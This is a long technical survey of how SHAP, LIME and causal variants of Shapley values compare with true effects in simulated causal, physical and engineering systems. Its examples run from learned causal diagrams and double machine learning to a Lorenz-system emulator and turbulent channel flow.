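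Even without collider errors, a cc-Shapley score is not a causal effect. Glucose scores +17 here, but lowering a patient's glucose would not remove the diabetes. Confounding also remains. If the pump factory recorded wear and drew the correct diagram, cc-Shapley would still give a hot pump's temperature 11 points, half of its association with failure, because one of the two contexts is empty and so does not adjust for wear. The method also requires the whole diagram, assumes it omits no common causes, and needs two fitted models for every feature in every context.

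### Learning the diagram from data

If nobody knows the diagram, an algorithm can try to infer one. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the *PC algorithm*. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if the two are independent, either outright or once some other variables are known. It then looks for colliders. For example, carbohydrates and diabetes are independent until the glucose reading is known, so both arrows must point into glucose.

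Other links may have no detectable direction. Fertiliser and leaf area are associated whichever one causes the other, so with only those two variables PC would leave the link without an arrow. Another algorithm, IDA, lists the diagrams that remain possible and estimates the strength of each arrow by regression.

Causal SHAP computes Shapley values with an intervention-based value function, as Heskes and colleagues do. It then multiplies each feature's contribution by that feature's share of the total estimated effect on the outcome, and rescales the scores to add up to the prediction. A feature with no causal path to the outcome gets zero, even if the model relies on it heavily, and the rescaling redistributes its contribution to other features. The scores therefore mix model influence with estimated causal effect, which makes a unit of the score hard to interpret.

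Ng and colleagues simulated a lung cancer risk that depends on smoking and stress, both of which also increase coffee drinking. KernelSHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. They also simulated heart disease risk, which diet and sleep affect through body mass index. The PC algorithm recovered the causal diagram in both simulations. However, the reference scores came from running ordinary SHAP with the misleading features removed, so a close match shows only agreement with that version of SHAP. In the heart disease simulation, the reference score for sleep was 3.64. Causal SHAP gave sleep 2.24 and Shapley Flow gave it 3.93, which was closer, but Shapley Flow did much worse on diet.

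On two medical datasets, the researchers gave a model the features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how well it predicted. Causal SHAP scored best on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, with 0.8594 against 0.8589 for conditional SHAP on irritable bowel syndrome, and 0.6271 against 0.6263 for KernelSHAP on colorectal cancer. These margins are much smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02. Features also score well on this test if they predict well, whether or not they are causes.

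PC assumes that no hidden variable influences the data. In the pump factory it would keep the link between temperature and failure, because no recorded variable accounts for their association. Frye and colleagues note that the performance of such algorithms varies widely. Martin and Haufe used a learned diagram successfully in their simulations, but they had generated the data with linear effects and non-normal noise, as their algorithm requires.

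### When the diagram is wrong

An error in the diagram can completely change a score without being detectable from the data. Reversing the arrow between fertiliser and leaf area changes fertiliser's asymmetric score from 1 to 0. A partial diagram is safer if the analyst leaves out doubtful arrows and uses a method that accepts groups of features. The analyst still has to specify whether a hidden cause or mutual influence connects the features in a group, and causal Shapley values depend on that choice.

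A missing confounder is worse, because it can produce a definite but wrong answer. If the pump engineers draw an arrow from temperature to failure and leave out wear, the do-Shapley value of a hot pump's temperature becomes 22 points instead of 0. If they draw the same arrow but include wear as a hidden common cause, the records can't determine the effect, so the calculation has no answer, which is more useful to the manager than a wrong one.

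Jung and colleagues show that the data and diagram determine every value if hidden common causes don't connect any variable to its own direct effects, even through a chain of other variables. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also allows hidden confounders as long as the data and diagram determine every value, but it assumes the diagram is known. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes it much faster to check whether the values can be determined, by testing variables one at a time instead of in every combination. It leaves the effect of a wrong diagram to future work, so users have little guidance on how much an error in the diagram could change their scores.

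### Estimating the effect directly

Anyone with a diagram good enough for do-Shapley values could also estimate the effect of a particular action, which is usually the better choice for a single decision. In the earlier harvest example, fertiliser has an effect of 1.6. With the correct diagram, unlimited data and both variables at 1, its do-Shapley value is 0.8, because the method divides the credit between fertiliser and leaf area. A farmer comparing the price of fertiliser with the value of the extra crop needs the full effect of 1.6.

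A direct estimate also depends on less of the diagram. The farmer has to know what influences both fertiliser use and the harvest, but the arrows among unrelated features don't matter. Do-Shapley values require the effect of setting each combination of features, and ten features have 1,024 combinations. Jung and colleagues estimate these values with several methods, including double machine learning, but the same methods can estimate a single effect on its own.

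Do-Shapley values are more useful when several causes acted together and someone wants to divide the result among them. A company might ask how much of a customer's predicted renewal to credit to discounts, upgrades and sales calls. The division is calculated from the values v(S), each of which is the average outcome when somebody fixes the variables in S. Experiments can test these values but not the division itself. A field trial could confirm that fertiliser adds 1.6 to the harvest, but no trial could show whether its share of the credit should be 0.8, as in do-Shapley, or the full 1.6, as in the asymmetric version.

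## Simulated data in which the true effects are known

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted how often business researchers treat SHAP and LIME scores as findings about the real world. They then compared the scores with known effects in simulated data.

### What business researchers conclude from the scores

The revised version of the study, from early 2026, covers 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. Of these, 94% used SHAP. Researchers ranked features by strength in 97.8% of the papers and also gave each feature a direction, up or down, in 75.4%.

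Ragodos and colleagues classed 42.5% of the papers as problematic because the researchers treated a feature's effect on the model's prediction as an effect on the real outcome. Researchers could write that a feature raises the *predicted* chance of losing a customer, but not that it raises the actual chance. The rate was 16.1% in 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% in the other 125.

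A paper could count toward the 42.5% without making a causal claim, because claiming an association with the real outcome was enough on that point. It also had to draw practical recommendations from the scores and give no warning about their limits. Both people and a language model classified the papers, and the researchers reread those whose classifications differed. The published instructions rate severity from 1 to 3 but set the threshold at 4, so it is unclear how strict the classification was.

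A typical claim in these papers is that a positive SHAP value means the feature promotes the outcome. This can be wrong even if the model is perfect. In a linear model, for example, a feature with a coefficient of 2 has a SHAP value of −2 when it is one unit below its mean, even though raising the feature would raise the outcome. If the feature's values are spread evenly around the mean, half of all cases have this misleading negative sign.

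### Eighty-one datasets

For their own test, Ragodos and colleagues generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases, with a yes-or-no outcome for each case. The formula for the outcome added up the features, each multiplied by a random coefficient between −1 and 1. The researchers varied the number of features (10, 20 or 30), the number of squared features added to the formula (0, 5 or 10), the number of products of two features added to it (0, 5 or 10), and the correlation between one pair of features (0, 0.5 or 1). For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model and kept the most accurate.

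To test direction, the researchers raised or lowered one feature by up to three standard deviations and held the others fixed. A score passed if it moved in the same direction as the true outcome. Using the change in the score avoids the problem with signs. In the linear example, raising the feature to its mean changes the score from −2 to 0, which correctly indicates a positive effect.

To test strength, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score, first for the trained model and then for the true formula. They measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation. This shows whether the model learned the formula well enough to reproduce its SHAP ranking, but not whether SHAP is a good measure of the size of an effect, because both rankings were computed with SHAP.

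On average, both methods did well on both tests, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, SHAP's ranking agreement fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance. Someone with a single real dataset usually can't tell in advance whether it is one of the bad ones.

### Accuracy, repairs and a warning sign

SHAP scores were more reliable when the model was more accurate. Between 70% and 90% accuracy, each gain of five percentage points came with a rise of about ten points in the share of effects whose direction SHAP got right.

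However, high accuracy did not guarantee correct attributions. For each dataset, Ragodos and colleagues compared the ten best models, whose accuracies differed by at most three percentage points. A feature's rank typically varied between these models by about a tenth of the number of features, but in one extreme case the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another. SHAP and LIME also did worse in datasets with correlated features, squared terms or products of features, all of which give models more ways to reach the same accuracy.

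The obvious fixes helped little. Increasing SHAP's baseline sample from 500 cases to 2,000 made no significant difference. The researchers report in their main text that averaging SHAP scores over the ten models improved direction, but in their appendix they report that it made direction significantly worse.

Comparing the ten models gave a more useful warning of inaccurate SHAP rankings. Across the datasets, the rankings tended to be more accurate when the models agreed more closely (correlation 0.79), but agreement was only weakly related to the accuracy of the directions (0.33). If equally good models rank the features very differently, an analyst has reason to distrust all the rankings. Agreement is less reassuring on real data, where all the models may omit the same confounder.

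Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurant survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method built for causal questions.

### Why customers renew

Dillon and colleagues simulated a subscription business, which is a harder test because the model doesn't receive two of the causes: how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer runs into. It receives eight recorded features for 10,000 customers. SHAP ranks discounts, advertising spend and reported bugs highest.

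The researchers found the true effects by setting one feature to a fixed value for every customer, rerunning the simulation and recording the average renewal rate. This procedure implements Pearl's do(x) in software. They compared the results with the SHAP plots, which show how a feature's score changes with the feature's value.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP plot | Reason |
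|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive, close to the true effect | Independent of all other causes |
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Hidden product need |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Hidden product need |
| Advertising spend | None | Positive | Summarises usage and upgrades |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Shares credit with interactions |

The code shows how badly the hidden need can distort the score for discounts. If one customer has a need of +1 on the simulation's scale and another has −1, sales staff offer the first an average discount of 19% and the second 31%. The simulation adds up influences on renewal as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The larger discount raises the second customer's log-odds by about 0.04 relative to the first customer's, while the lower need lowers them by about 2.5.

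Reported bugs have the opposite problem. Running into a bug makes renewal slightly less likely, but customers who need the product report more of the bugs they find.

Advertising spend reflects two real causes of renewal, monthly usage and how recently the customer upgraded. The simulation sets it slightly below monthly usage and adds 1 or 2 if the last upgrade was recent, when customers are especially likely to renew.

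Sales calls increase renewals, partly because each call counts as an interaction with the customer and interactions increase renewals. When the model has both features, it assigns most of this effect to interactions. Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, and its SHAP plot matched the true effect better. This works because the simulation assigns sales calls at random, so nothing confounds them. The same step would not correct the score for discounts.

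### Double machine learning

Dillon and colleagues used *double machine learning* to find, correctly, no evidence that advertising affects renewal. The method uses predictive models to remove the influence of recorded confounders, in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spend T from the possible confounders, and keep the part it can't predict, T̃.
2. Train a model to predict renewal Y from the same features, and keep the part it can't predict, Ỹ.
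3. Check whether T̃ predicts Ỹ. In the simplest version, the estimated effect is the slope

θ = Cov(T̃, Ỹ) / Var(T̃).

The unpredictable part of advertising works like a small accidental experiment. If advertising increased renewals, customers who received a little more of it than expected would renew more often than expected. In the simulation, they did not. The P-value was 0.85, which means that if advertising had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur 85% of the time. However, the random variation in advertising was only a few percent of usage, so the test might have missed a real effect.

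For discounts, the same method estimates a large negative effect, although the true one is slightly positive. The recorded features don't fully reveal product need, so T̃ still includes the extra discount that staff offered to customers with little need. If need changes renewal by γ per unit and the relationships are linear, the estimate becomes

θ + γ Cov(T̃, Ũ) / Var(T̃),

where Ũ is the part of need that the recorded features can't predict. The second term is negative because discounts rise as need falls. Collecting more customers would make the estimate more precise but leave this term in place.

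The analyst must also choose which features to adjust for. Adjusting for interactions, for example, would remove part of the effect of sales calls. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to adjust when in doubt, because omitting a confounder tends to create false effects, while unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split real ones. This advice fails for colliders, such as the glucose reading in the diabetes example.

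When a confounder is hidden, Dillon and colleagues recommend finding or creating some randomness. If the company can't assign a new product feature at random, it could email a random selection of customers to encourage them to try it, and use the difference between the groups to estimate the feature's effect.

### Benchmarks with suppressors

Stefan Haufe and several co-authors have built simulations for the narrower purpose of testing whether attribution methods highlight features that have no association with the outcome. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated images by adding together a pattern that depends on the image's class, a distracting pattern of random strength, and noise. Pixels that contain only the distracting pattern and noise act as suppressors, like the engine microphone.

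The researchers counted a pixel as important only if it was associated with the class. They tested a wide range of methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and most could not distinguish the important pixels from the suppressors.

Wilming and colleagues give the example of a blood marker that indicates a disease but has a different normal level in men and women. A model can diagnose the disease better if it is also given the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees a high attribution score for sex could wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk.

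Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the problem to a model with interactions. Two independent signals, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, determine the outcome, which is positive if they have the same sign and negative otherwise. A disturbance d affects the recorded features:

x<sub>1</sub> = s<sub>1</sub> + d, x<sub>2</sub> = s<sub>2</sub> − d, x<sub>3</sub> = d.

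The best classifier uses the sign of (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>3</sub>)(x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>), which equals s<sub>1</sub>s<sub>2</sub>. For a case with s<sub>1</sub> = 2 and s<sub>2</sub> = 1, the slopes of this product for the three features are 1, 2 and 1. The suppressor x<sub>3</sub> therefore has the same slope as x<sub>1</sub>, although x<sub>3</sub> has no association with the outcome. In a simulation, LIME, KernelSHAP and the plain gradient all gave x<sub>3</sub> substantial importance.

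Their remedy, *PatternLocal*, starts with a simple linear explanation of the model near the case, then scores each feature by its covariance with that explanation's output. Here the output is x<sub>1</sub> + 2x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>, which equals s<sub>1</sub> + 2s<sub>2</sub> because the disturbance cancels out. The suppressor therefore has zero covariance with the output and scores zero.

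The exact zero holds when the covariances come from the whole dataset. PatternLocal gives nearby cases more weight. In a very small neighbourhood the features vary almost independently, which would move the scores back towards the original slopes. The method therefore needs representative training data with enough cases near the one it explains.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of images of simple block shapes against noise. In some versions neighbouring pixels share noise, so background pixels can act as suppressors. PatternLocal consistently gave fewer false positives than the other methods, but it corrects only for suppressors. In the pump factory, temperature is strongly associated with failure, so the method would still give it a high score.

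### A watermark on pictures of dogs

Users of attribution methods often hope to detect when a model relies on a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can by adding a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to identify the animal. In another, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the animal. A third had no watermarks.

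The networks trained on the first set used the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, was 0.92 on images like those in their training set but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the second set scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to each network's output for the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for all three kinds of network. For Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, the presence of the watermark explained 63% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training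 explained 2%. For the four other methods, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation, and whether it had been informative or uninformative explained at most 3%.

Reversing the colour code so that larger numbers meant darker pixels left the pictures looking the same, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, probably because it multiplies the network's sensitivity by the distance between a pixel's value and the baseline. Its scores therefore depend on how the image stores brightness.

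Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect conspicuous parts of the image and hardly reflect what the network has learned. Their test doesn't fully support the second claim, because they compared the scores with the watermark's role in training, not with how much the watermark changed each network's output. Watermarks did affect the networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on images where most dogs and few cats had a watermark. Highlighting the watermark may therefore have been partly correct as a description of what influenced the networks' output. But it would not help anyone find the shortcut, because the highlighting was much the same for networks that had learned no shortcut.

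### How far simulated results carry over

Some rankings in the 81 datasets were poor even though the models were given every cause and thousands of cases, with very little noise. Real data with correlated features and interactions can produce the same errors, and usually have hidden causes as well.

Success depends more on the structure that the researcher assumed. SHAP got most directions right in the 81 datasets, but a researcher could reverse many of them by adding a strong enough hidden cause, such as product need, to the formulas. The correct result for the economy in the subscription business likewise depends on one line of code that makes the economy independent of everything else.

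An analyst can use this dependence to check a causal claim before making it, by simulating rival explanations that fit the same records, like the two pump factories, and seeing whether SHAP gives them different scores.

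## Tests against known physical equations

Dillon and colleagues could measure the true effects in their subscription business because they had written its rules. Physicists also have rules for many systems: equations that give each variable's rate of change in any state. Anyone can solve these equations from two starting states that differ in only one variable, and the difference between the outcomes is that variable's causal effect within the system. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* to test seven attribution methods on a simplified model of a moving fluid.

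### One equation, three correct answers

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the model in 1963. It reduces convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below, to three equations:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Here x is the speed of the circulation, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The values of x, y and z at one moment determine all their later values, so no hidden variable can act as a confounder. The system is also chaotic, meaning a tiny change in the starting state can grow into a large one.

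Even with the exact equations, a variable's influence can be measured in more than one way. One example is the rate of change of z when x = 8, y = 6 and z = 30. The *local sensitivity* is the change in this rate per unit change in a variable. It equals y for x, x for y, and −8/3 for z. The *state-weighted sensitivity* multiplies the local sensitivity by the variable's current value. The *integrated sensitivity* averages the local sensitivity along a straight line from a baseline state to the current state, then multiplies the average by the variable's difference from its baseline value. The table uses a baseline of x = 0, y = 0 and z = 24, which is close to the system's long-run average.

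| Variable | Local | State-weighted | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 8 | 6 | 48 | 24 |
| y = 6 | 8 | 48 | 24 |
| z = 30 | −2.7 | −80 | −16 |

In absolute value, y has the largest local sensitivity, z has the largest state-weighted sensitivity, and x and y tie for the largest integrated sensitivity. Only the integrated sensitivities add up to the difference in the rate between the baseline (−64) and the current state (−32). Marginal SHAP with this single baseline would give the same values as the integrated sensitivities.

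The state-weighted result for z also depends on where its zero point is set. If the analyst measures each variable from its average, as is common when training neural networks, z's current value becomes 6 and its state-weighted sensitivity shrinks from −80 to −16. z then ranks last, although the physics is the same.

### Earlier benchmarks in the earth sciences

The earlier benchmarks that Higgs and colleagues build on used invented formulas. In 2022, Antonios Mamalakis and colleagues generated data in which the outcome was a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so an input's true contribution is the value of its function. If the function is x² and x is 3, the input contributes 9 to the outcome, while its local sensitivity is 6. This benchmark showed that contributions and sensitivities are different quantities. The same group also tested convolutional networks, which are designed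 for images and maps, on an idealised problem with known answers.

A 2023 follow-up used a network that estimates the global average temperature from a temperature map. The attributions for its 2022 estimate highlighted the tropics and subtropics when the baseline was 0 °C, but land and mid-latitude oceans when the baseline was temperatures from 1850 to 1880.

Sums of separate functions are an easy test for SHAP because it scores them correctly relative to the baseline. Any error must therefore come from the trained network. Such a benchmark can't reveal errors that arise when inputs interact, as x and y do in Lorenz's third equation.

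Physical processes in the atmosphere often interact nonlinearly, and a model has to represent these interactions using many measurements that depend on one another across space and time. This makes it hard to interpret the model's attribution scores as a description of any single process. Higgs and colleagues describe this difficulty, citing Silva and Keller's 2024 paper on the limits of explanation methods for process-level understanding in the atmospheric sciences.

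### The Lorenz test

Higgs and colleagues trained an *emulator*, a model that imitates a physical simulation. Their neural network takes the current values of x, y and z and predicts their values 0.25 time units later, an interval that takes 25 small steps to simulate with the equations. The data came from a single run of 200,000 steps. The network explained 99.99% of the variance (R² = 0.9999) in the final fifth of that run, which was held out from training.

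Higgs and colleagues then computed three references from the equations alone. The first was local sensitivity, which they calculated with the *tangent-linear model*, a standard tool in weather forecasting that tracks how a tiny change in the starting state grows through all the steps of the forecast. For each starting state it gives nine values, one for each pairing of a starting variable with a forecast variable. They weighted these sensitivities by the state to get the second reference, and integrated them from a baseline to get the third.

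| Reference from the equations | Methods that match it |
|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | Plain gradient |
| State-weighted sensitivity | Gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Integrated sensitivity | Integrated gradients, SHAP |

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* divides the network's output among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the inputs. The researchers tried three rules for the division, which brought the number of methods to seven. For SHAP, they calculated exact Shapley values, using the average state as the baseline.

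Across 500 states, every group of methods agreed best with its own reference.

| Measure of agreement | Matched reference | Mismatched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of signs that agree | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Correlation of magnitudes | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

The magnitude figures for matched references exclude the alpha-1-beta-0 rule for relevance propagation, which passes back only positive contributions and so discards any that lower the forecast. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with those of gradient × input, compared with 0.95 for the other two rules.

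Higgs and colleagues attribute the fairly high sign agreement with mismatched references to the equations, which fix the sign of each local sensitivity. That can't be the whole explanation, because weighting by the state can reverse a sign. If x were −8 instead of 8 in the earlier example, its local sensitivity would still be 6, but its state-weighted sensitivity would be −48. Guessing would get about half the signs right, so an agreement of 0.65 is only a modest success.

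SHAP's scores agreed well with the integrated reference, which concerns the difference between a forecast and the forecast from an average state. A forecaster who wants to know what a small change in today's conditions would do should use the gradient, which measures local sensitivity. SHAP can come closer to measuring this sensitivity with a different baseline. When the researchers filled in unknown features from real states near the one they were explaining, SHAP's pattern of importance resembled the gradient's.

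High agreement with a matched reference is limited evidence that the attribution method being tested explains well, because each reference applies an attribution formula to the true sensitivities instead of the network's. Comparing the network's gradient with the tangent-linear model therefore tests whether the network learned the right sensitivities, but not whether the gradient is a good explanation. The comparison is slightly more demanding for SHAP, because its formula differs from that of the integrated reference. For a term such as x²y with a baseline of zero, the integrated reference gives x two thirds of the credit, while SHAP gives it half.

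Summing the absolute scores for all three forecast variables can also hide physical detail. SHAP ranked y as the most important input overall, mostly because of its influence on the forecast of z, but a chart of the summed scores would not show this.

### Accurate forecasts with wrong sensitivities

A network can predict almost perfectly and still respond incorrectly to changes in its inputs. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. Training usually penalizes errors in the outputs but not in the slopes.

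In the Lorenz system, the emulator's sensitivities and its forecasts are most accurate in different places. The system's states trace out two loops, or lobes. Small changes usually have little effect within a lobe, but in the corridor between the lobes they can determine which lobe the system enters next, so they grow quickly in some directions. Higgs and colleagues measured this by *anisotropy*, the ratio of the fastest to the slowest growth of a small change.

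For six of the seven methods, the mismatch with the matched reference fell as anisotropy rose (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80). Forecast errors instead rose with anisotropy (correlation 0.23). Agreement with the physics therefore tended to be worst in the stable lobes, where forecasts were best.

Their explanation is that a network can forecast adequately in the stable lobes even if its sensitivities are wrong, but must get them roughly right to forecast at all in the unstable region. Suppose that in a stable lobe the true forecast changes by 0.1 for each unit of an input, and a network has learned −0.1. If the input is one unit from its usual value, the forecast is wrong by only 0.2. In an unstable region where the true change is 5, a network that had learned −5 would be wrong by 10.

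The correlation of 0.23 is weak, so this is a tendency with many exceptions. Part of the trend may also come from how the researchers measured mismatch, since they compared the pattern of the nine values and ignored their overall size. Where one direction of growth dominates, a network that gets that direction right will score well even if its smaller sensitivities are wrong. Still, the result is enough to rule out forecast accuracy as a measure of how realistic an explanation is.

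Studies that use attributions to select features face the same problem. Kim and colleagues (2022) applied relevance propagation to a network that predicts fine-particle air pollution. A small subset of the inputs received about 80% of the relevance, and a network retrained on that subset predicted about as well as the original. Higgs and colleagues accept this as evidence that the subset is sufficient for prediction, but caution that it doesn't identify the mechanism, since the discarded inputs may be correlated with the ones that remain.

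### Weather models

In a physics-based weather model, the equations for fluid motion, heat and conservation limit how a change in one place can affect another. In a blog post, Higgs (2026) contrasts these models with AI forecasting models, which lack their decades of development and validation. The physical models provide an approximate reference for the AI models. Many have an *adjoint*, a companion program that traces one forecast quantity, such as the wind energy in a storm, back to every starting value that influenced it. The gradient of an AI model is mathematically the same kind of quantity as the adjoint's output.

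The two comparisons that Higgs and colleagues review had different outcomes. In Baño-Medina and colleagues' (2025) study of the cyclone Xynthia, the AI model's gradient and the physical adjoint identified the same narrow band of moisture as the main driver of the storm's intensification. The AI model's map was smoother, but its sensitivities were in physically sensible places.

Tian and colleagues (2026) found serious errors in GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting. Its sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too large. It also remained sensitive to conditions at the point of the original disturbance and lacked the upstream pattern expected from physics. A second model, which combines physical equations with learned components, had noisy sensitivities that varied from one vertical level to the next. The gradients were numerically exact in both cases, so the faults lay in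 what the models had learned.

GraphCast's gradients can still be useful. Vonich and Hakim (2026) used them to adjust the starting data for its forecasts, which reduced errors ten days ahead by 86%. Higgs and colleagues interpret the adjustments as corrections to systematic errors in the data. But the adjustments could also improve the forecasts by compensating for errors in GraphCast itself, and the improvement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

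Neither comparison with an adjoint tested SHAP, because an adjoint provides only local sensitivities. No one yet knows whether operational weather models also have less realistic sensitivities where they forecast best.

### Emulators of engineering simulations

A detailed simulation of an aircraft or a furnace can take hours, so engineers run it at a limited number of settings, train a fast emulator on the results and use the emulator to explore the design. Because they choose the settings, they can vary the inputs independently, which prevents confounding in the training data. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that correlated inputs are therefore rarely a problem in design exploration. Correlations can return in studies of reliability or uncertainty, where the inputs follow real conditions. On an offshore platform, for example, strong winds and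 high waves tend to occur together.

Attributions can rank inputs incorrectly even when the inputs are independent. For example, suppose a simulator calculates 10a + b + c, where each input has a standard deviation of 1. One emulator learns 10a + b and another learns 10a + c. Both explain 99% of the variance, but c gets a score of zero in the first and b gets a score of zero in the second. An accurate emulator can't ignore a, because without it the emulator could explain at most 2% of the variance. But if another input were nearly a copy of a, an emulator could use that input instead and still be accurate.

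Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They object to the usual practice of choosing an emulator for its accuracy alone. An engineer who does this could base a design decision on an accident of the training algorithm.

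Their workflow makes consistent explanations a second requirement. It compares different kinds of emulator using global explanations, such as Sobol' indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. It also uses local explanations, such as SHAP, which concern a single design. The workflow measures how consistently the emulators rank the inputs and compares their explanations with the original simulator's. Where the explanations diverge, the engineers run the simulator at more settings and refine the emulators.

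Saves and colleagues apply this to the design of a hybrid-electric aircraft and to a simulation of segregation in a city. The city simulation includes chance, so repeated runs with the same settings give different results. An emulator can fit this noise as if it were the effect of an input, and the SHAP scores would then reflect the noise. The workflow therefore also checks the emulator's uncertainty estimates. If the squared errors average four times the predicted variance, the emulator is overconfident, and small differences between scores may not be meaningful.

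Emulators can agree and still be wrong, especially if they were trained on the same simulator runs. If none of those runs reached the angle at which a wing stalls, no emulator could learn from them that the angle suddenly becomes critical there. An engineer can check the emulators' attributions by changing the simulator's inputs directly. Calculating exact marginal SHAP values on the simulator is usually impractical. With ten inputs and a baseline sample of 100 designs, a single explanation would take about 102,000 runs, or nearly 12 years at an hour each. Changing one input at a time takes only 11 runs, including one for the original design. This doesn't reproduce the SHAP scores, and it can miss interactions, but it tests whether changing the top-ranked input has the effect the engineer expects.

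*Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a similar check for industrial processes. It compares scores from explanation methods with known sensitivities in a toy dataset and in a simulation of an electric arc furnace, which melts steel. The scores must be rescaled first because their sizes differ between methods. It is therefore easier to test whether rankings agree than to test an effect in physical units.

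### When nobody knows the equations

The Lorenz emulator received the complete state of its system, without measurement noise. When a variable is missing, a model can predict perfectly and still give the wrong sensitivity. Suppose an instrument recorded y and z but not x, and x equaled y throughout the data. The best model for the rate of change of z would be y² − (8/3)z, and its predictions would be perfect. At y = 8, its local sensitivity to y would be 16. In the true equation, raising y alone has an effect of only 8, and the other 8 comes from x changing along with y. Someone who knew the equations would see the error, but it could not be detected from the recorded data.

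The difference between local, state-weighted and integrated sensitivity is mathematical, so it applies whether or not anyone knows the equations. A researcher working from field measurements still has to choose the one that fits the scientific question. Higgs and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline from realistic states, reporting it with every attribution, and grouping correlated features.

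Another way to handle correlation is to remove features. Before using SHAP to study the low-pressure systems that bring monsoon rain to South Asia, Hunt and Turner (2024) removed features until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This makes the scores more stable, but the remaining features can get credit that belongs to the removed ones, as ice-cream sales did when temperature was missing.

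For systems without usable equations, Higgs and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on a simplified model of the same phenomenon whose dynamics are known. A climate scientist could train a network on output from a basic ocean model and check the network's attribution scores against the ocean model's equations before applying the same procedure to observations. If the scores didn't match the equations even with every variable recorded, there would be little reason to trust them on real measurements. Even if they did match, the scientist would still need evidence that the observations included every important cause.

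## Attributions used to control a turbulent flow

In a simulated turbulent flow, researchers know the governing equations and the velocity at every point, and they can act on the flow and measure the effect. This is the most favourable setting so far for giving SHAP scores a physical meaning. In one experiment, controllers trained to lower SHAP scores reduced drag more than controllers trained to lower drag.

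### Turbulence near a wall

When air or water moves fast enough along a surface, it breaks up into irregular eddies. The eddies bring fast fluid down to the surface, which greatly increases the friction on an aircraft or a truck. Researchers often study this in a *channel*, where fluid flows along a flat wall. They split the velocity at each point into the average for that height and a fluctuation, which has components u along the flow, v away from the wall and w sideways. The *fluctuation energy* is u² + v² + w².

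Distances near a wall are usually measured in *wall units*, which depend on the fluid's viscosity and the friction at the wall, and times are measured in matching *viscous time units*. The *friction Reynolds number* is the distance in wall units from the wall to the middle of the channel, or to the surface of an open channel. Flows with a higher friction Reynolds number contain a wider range of eddy sizes.

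Three kinds of structure dominate the classical description of these flows:

- *Streaks* are long, narrow regions of unusually fast or slow fluid.
- *Vortices* are regions where rotation outweighs shear.
- *Reynolds-stress events* are regions where the product uv is unusually large, so the fluid carries a lot of momentum towards or away from the wall. In an *ejection*, slow fluid rises from the wall. In a *sweep*, fast fluid descends towards it.

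In the usual account, vortices create streaks, which become unstable and break up, creating new vortices. Jiménez (2018), in *Machine-aided turbulence theory*, points out that researchers first noticed streaks in the movement of tracers, and picked out Reynolds-stress events because they contribute heavily to an important average. This history doesn't guarantee that streaks and Reynolds-stress events are the parts of the flow that most influence what it does next.

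### Scoring a forecast error

In *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning*, Cremades, Hoyas and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on a simulated channel flow with a friction Reynolds number of 125. The network used the velocities at one moment to predict those five viscous time units later, with an error of about 2%. The researchers then used SHAP to score each Reynolds-stress event. Ejections received 75% of the total score and sweeps 22%, but their scores per unit volume were almost equal. The events with the highest scores per unit volume were not those with the most Reynolds stress per unit volume.

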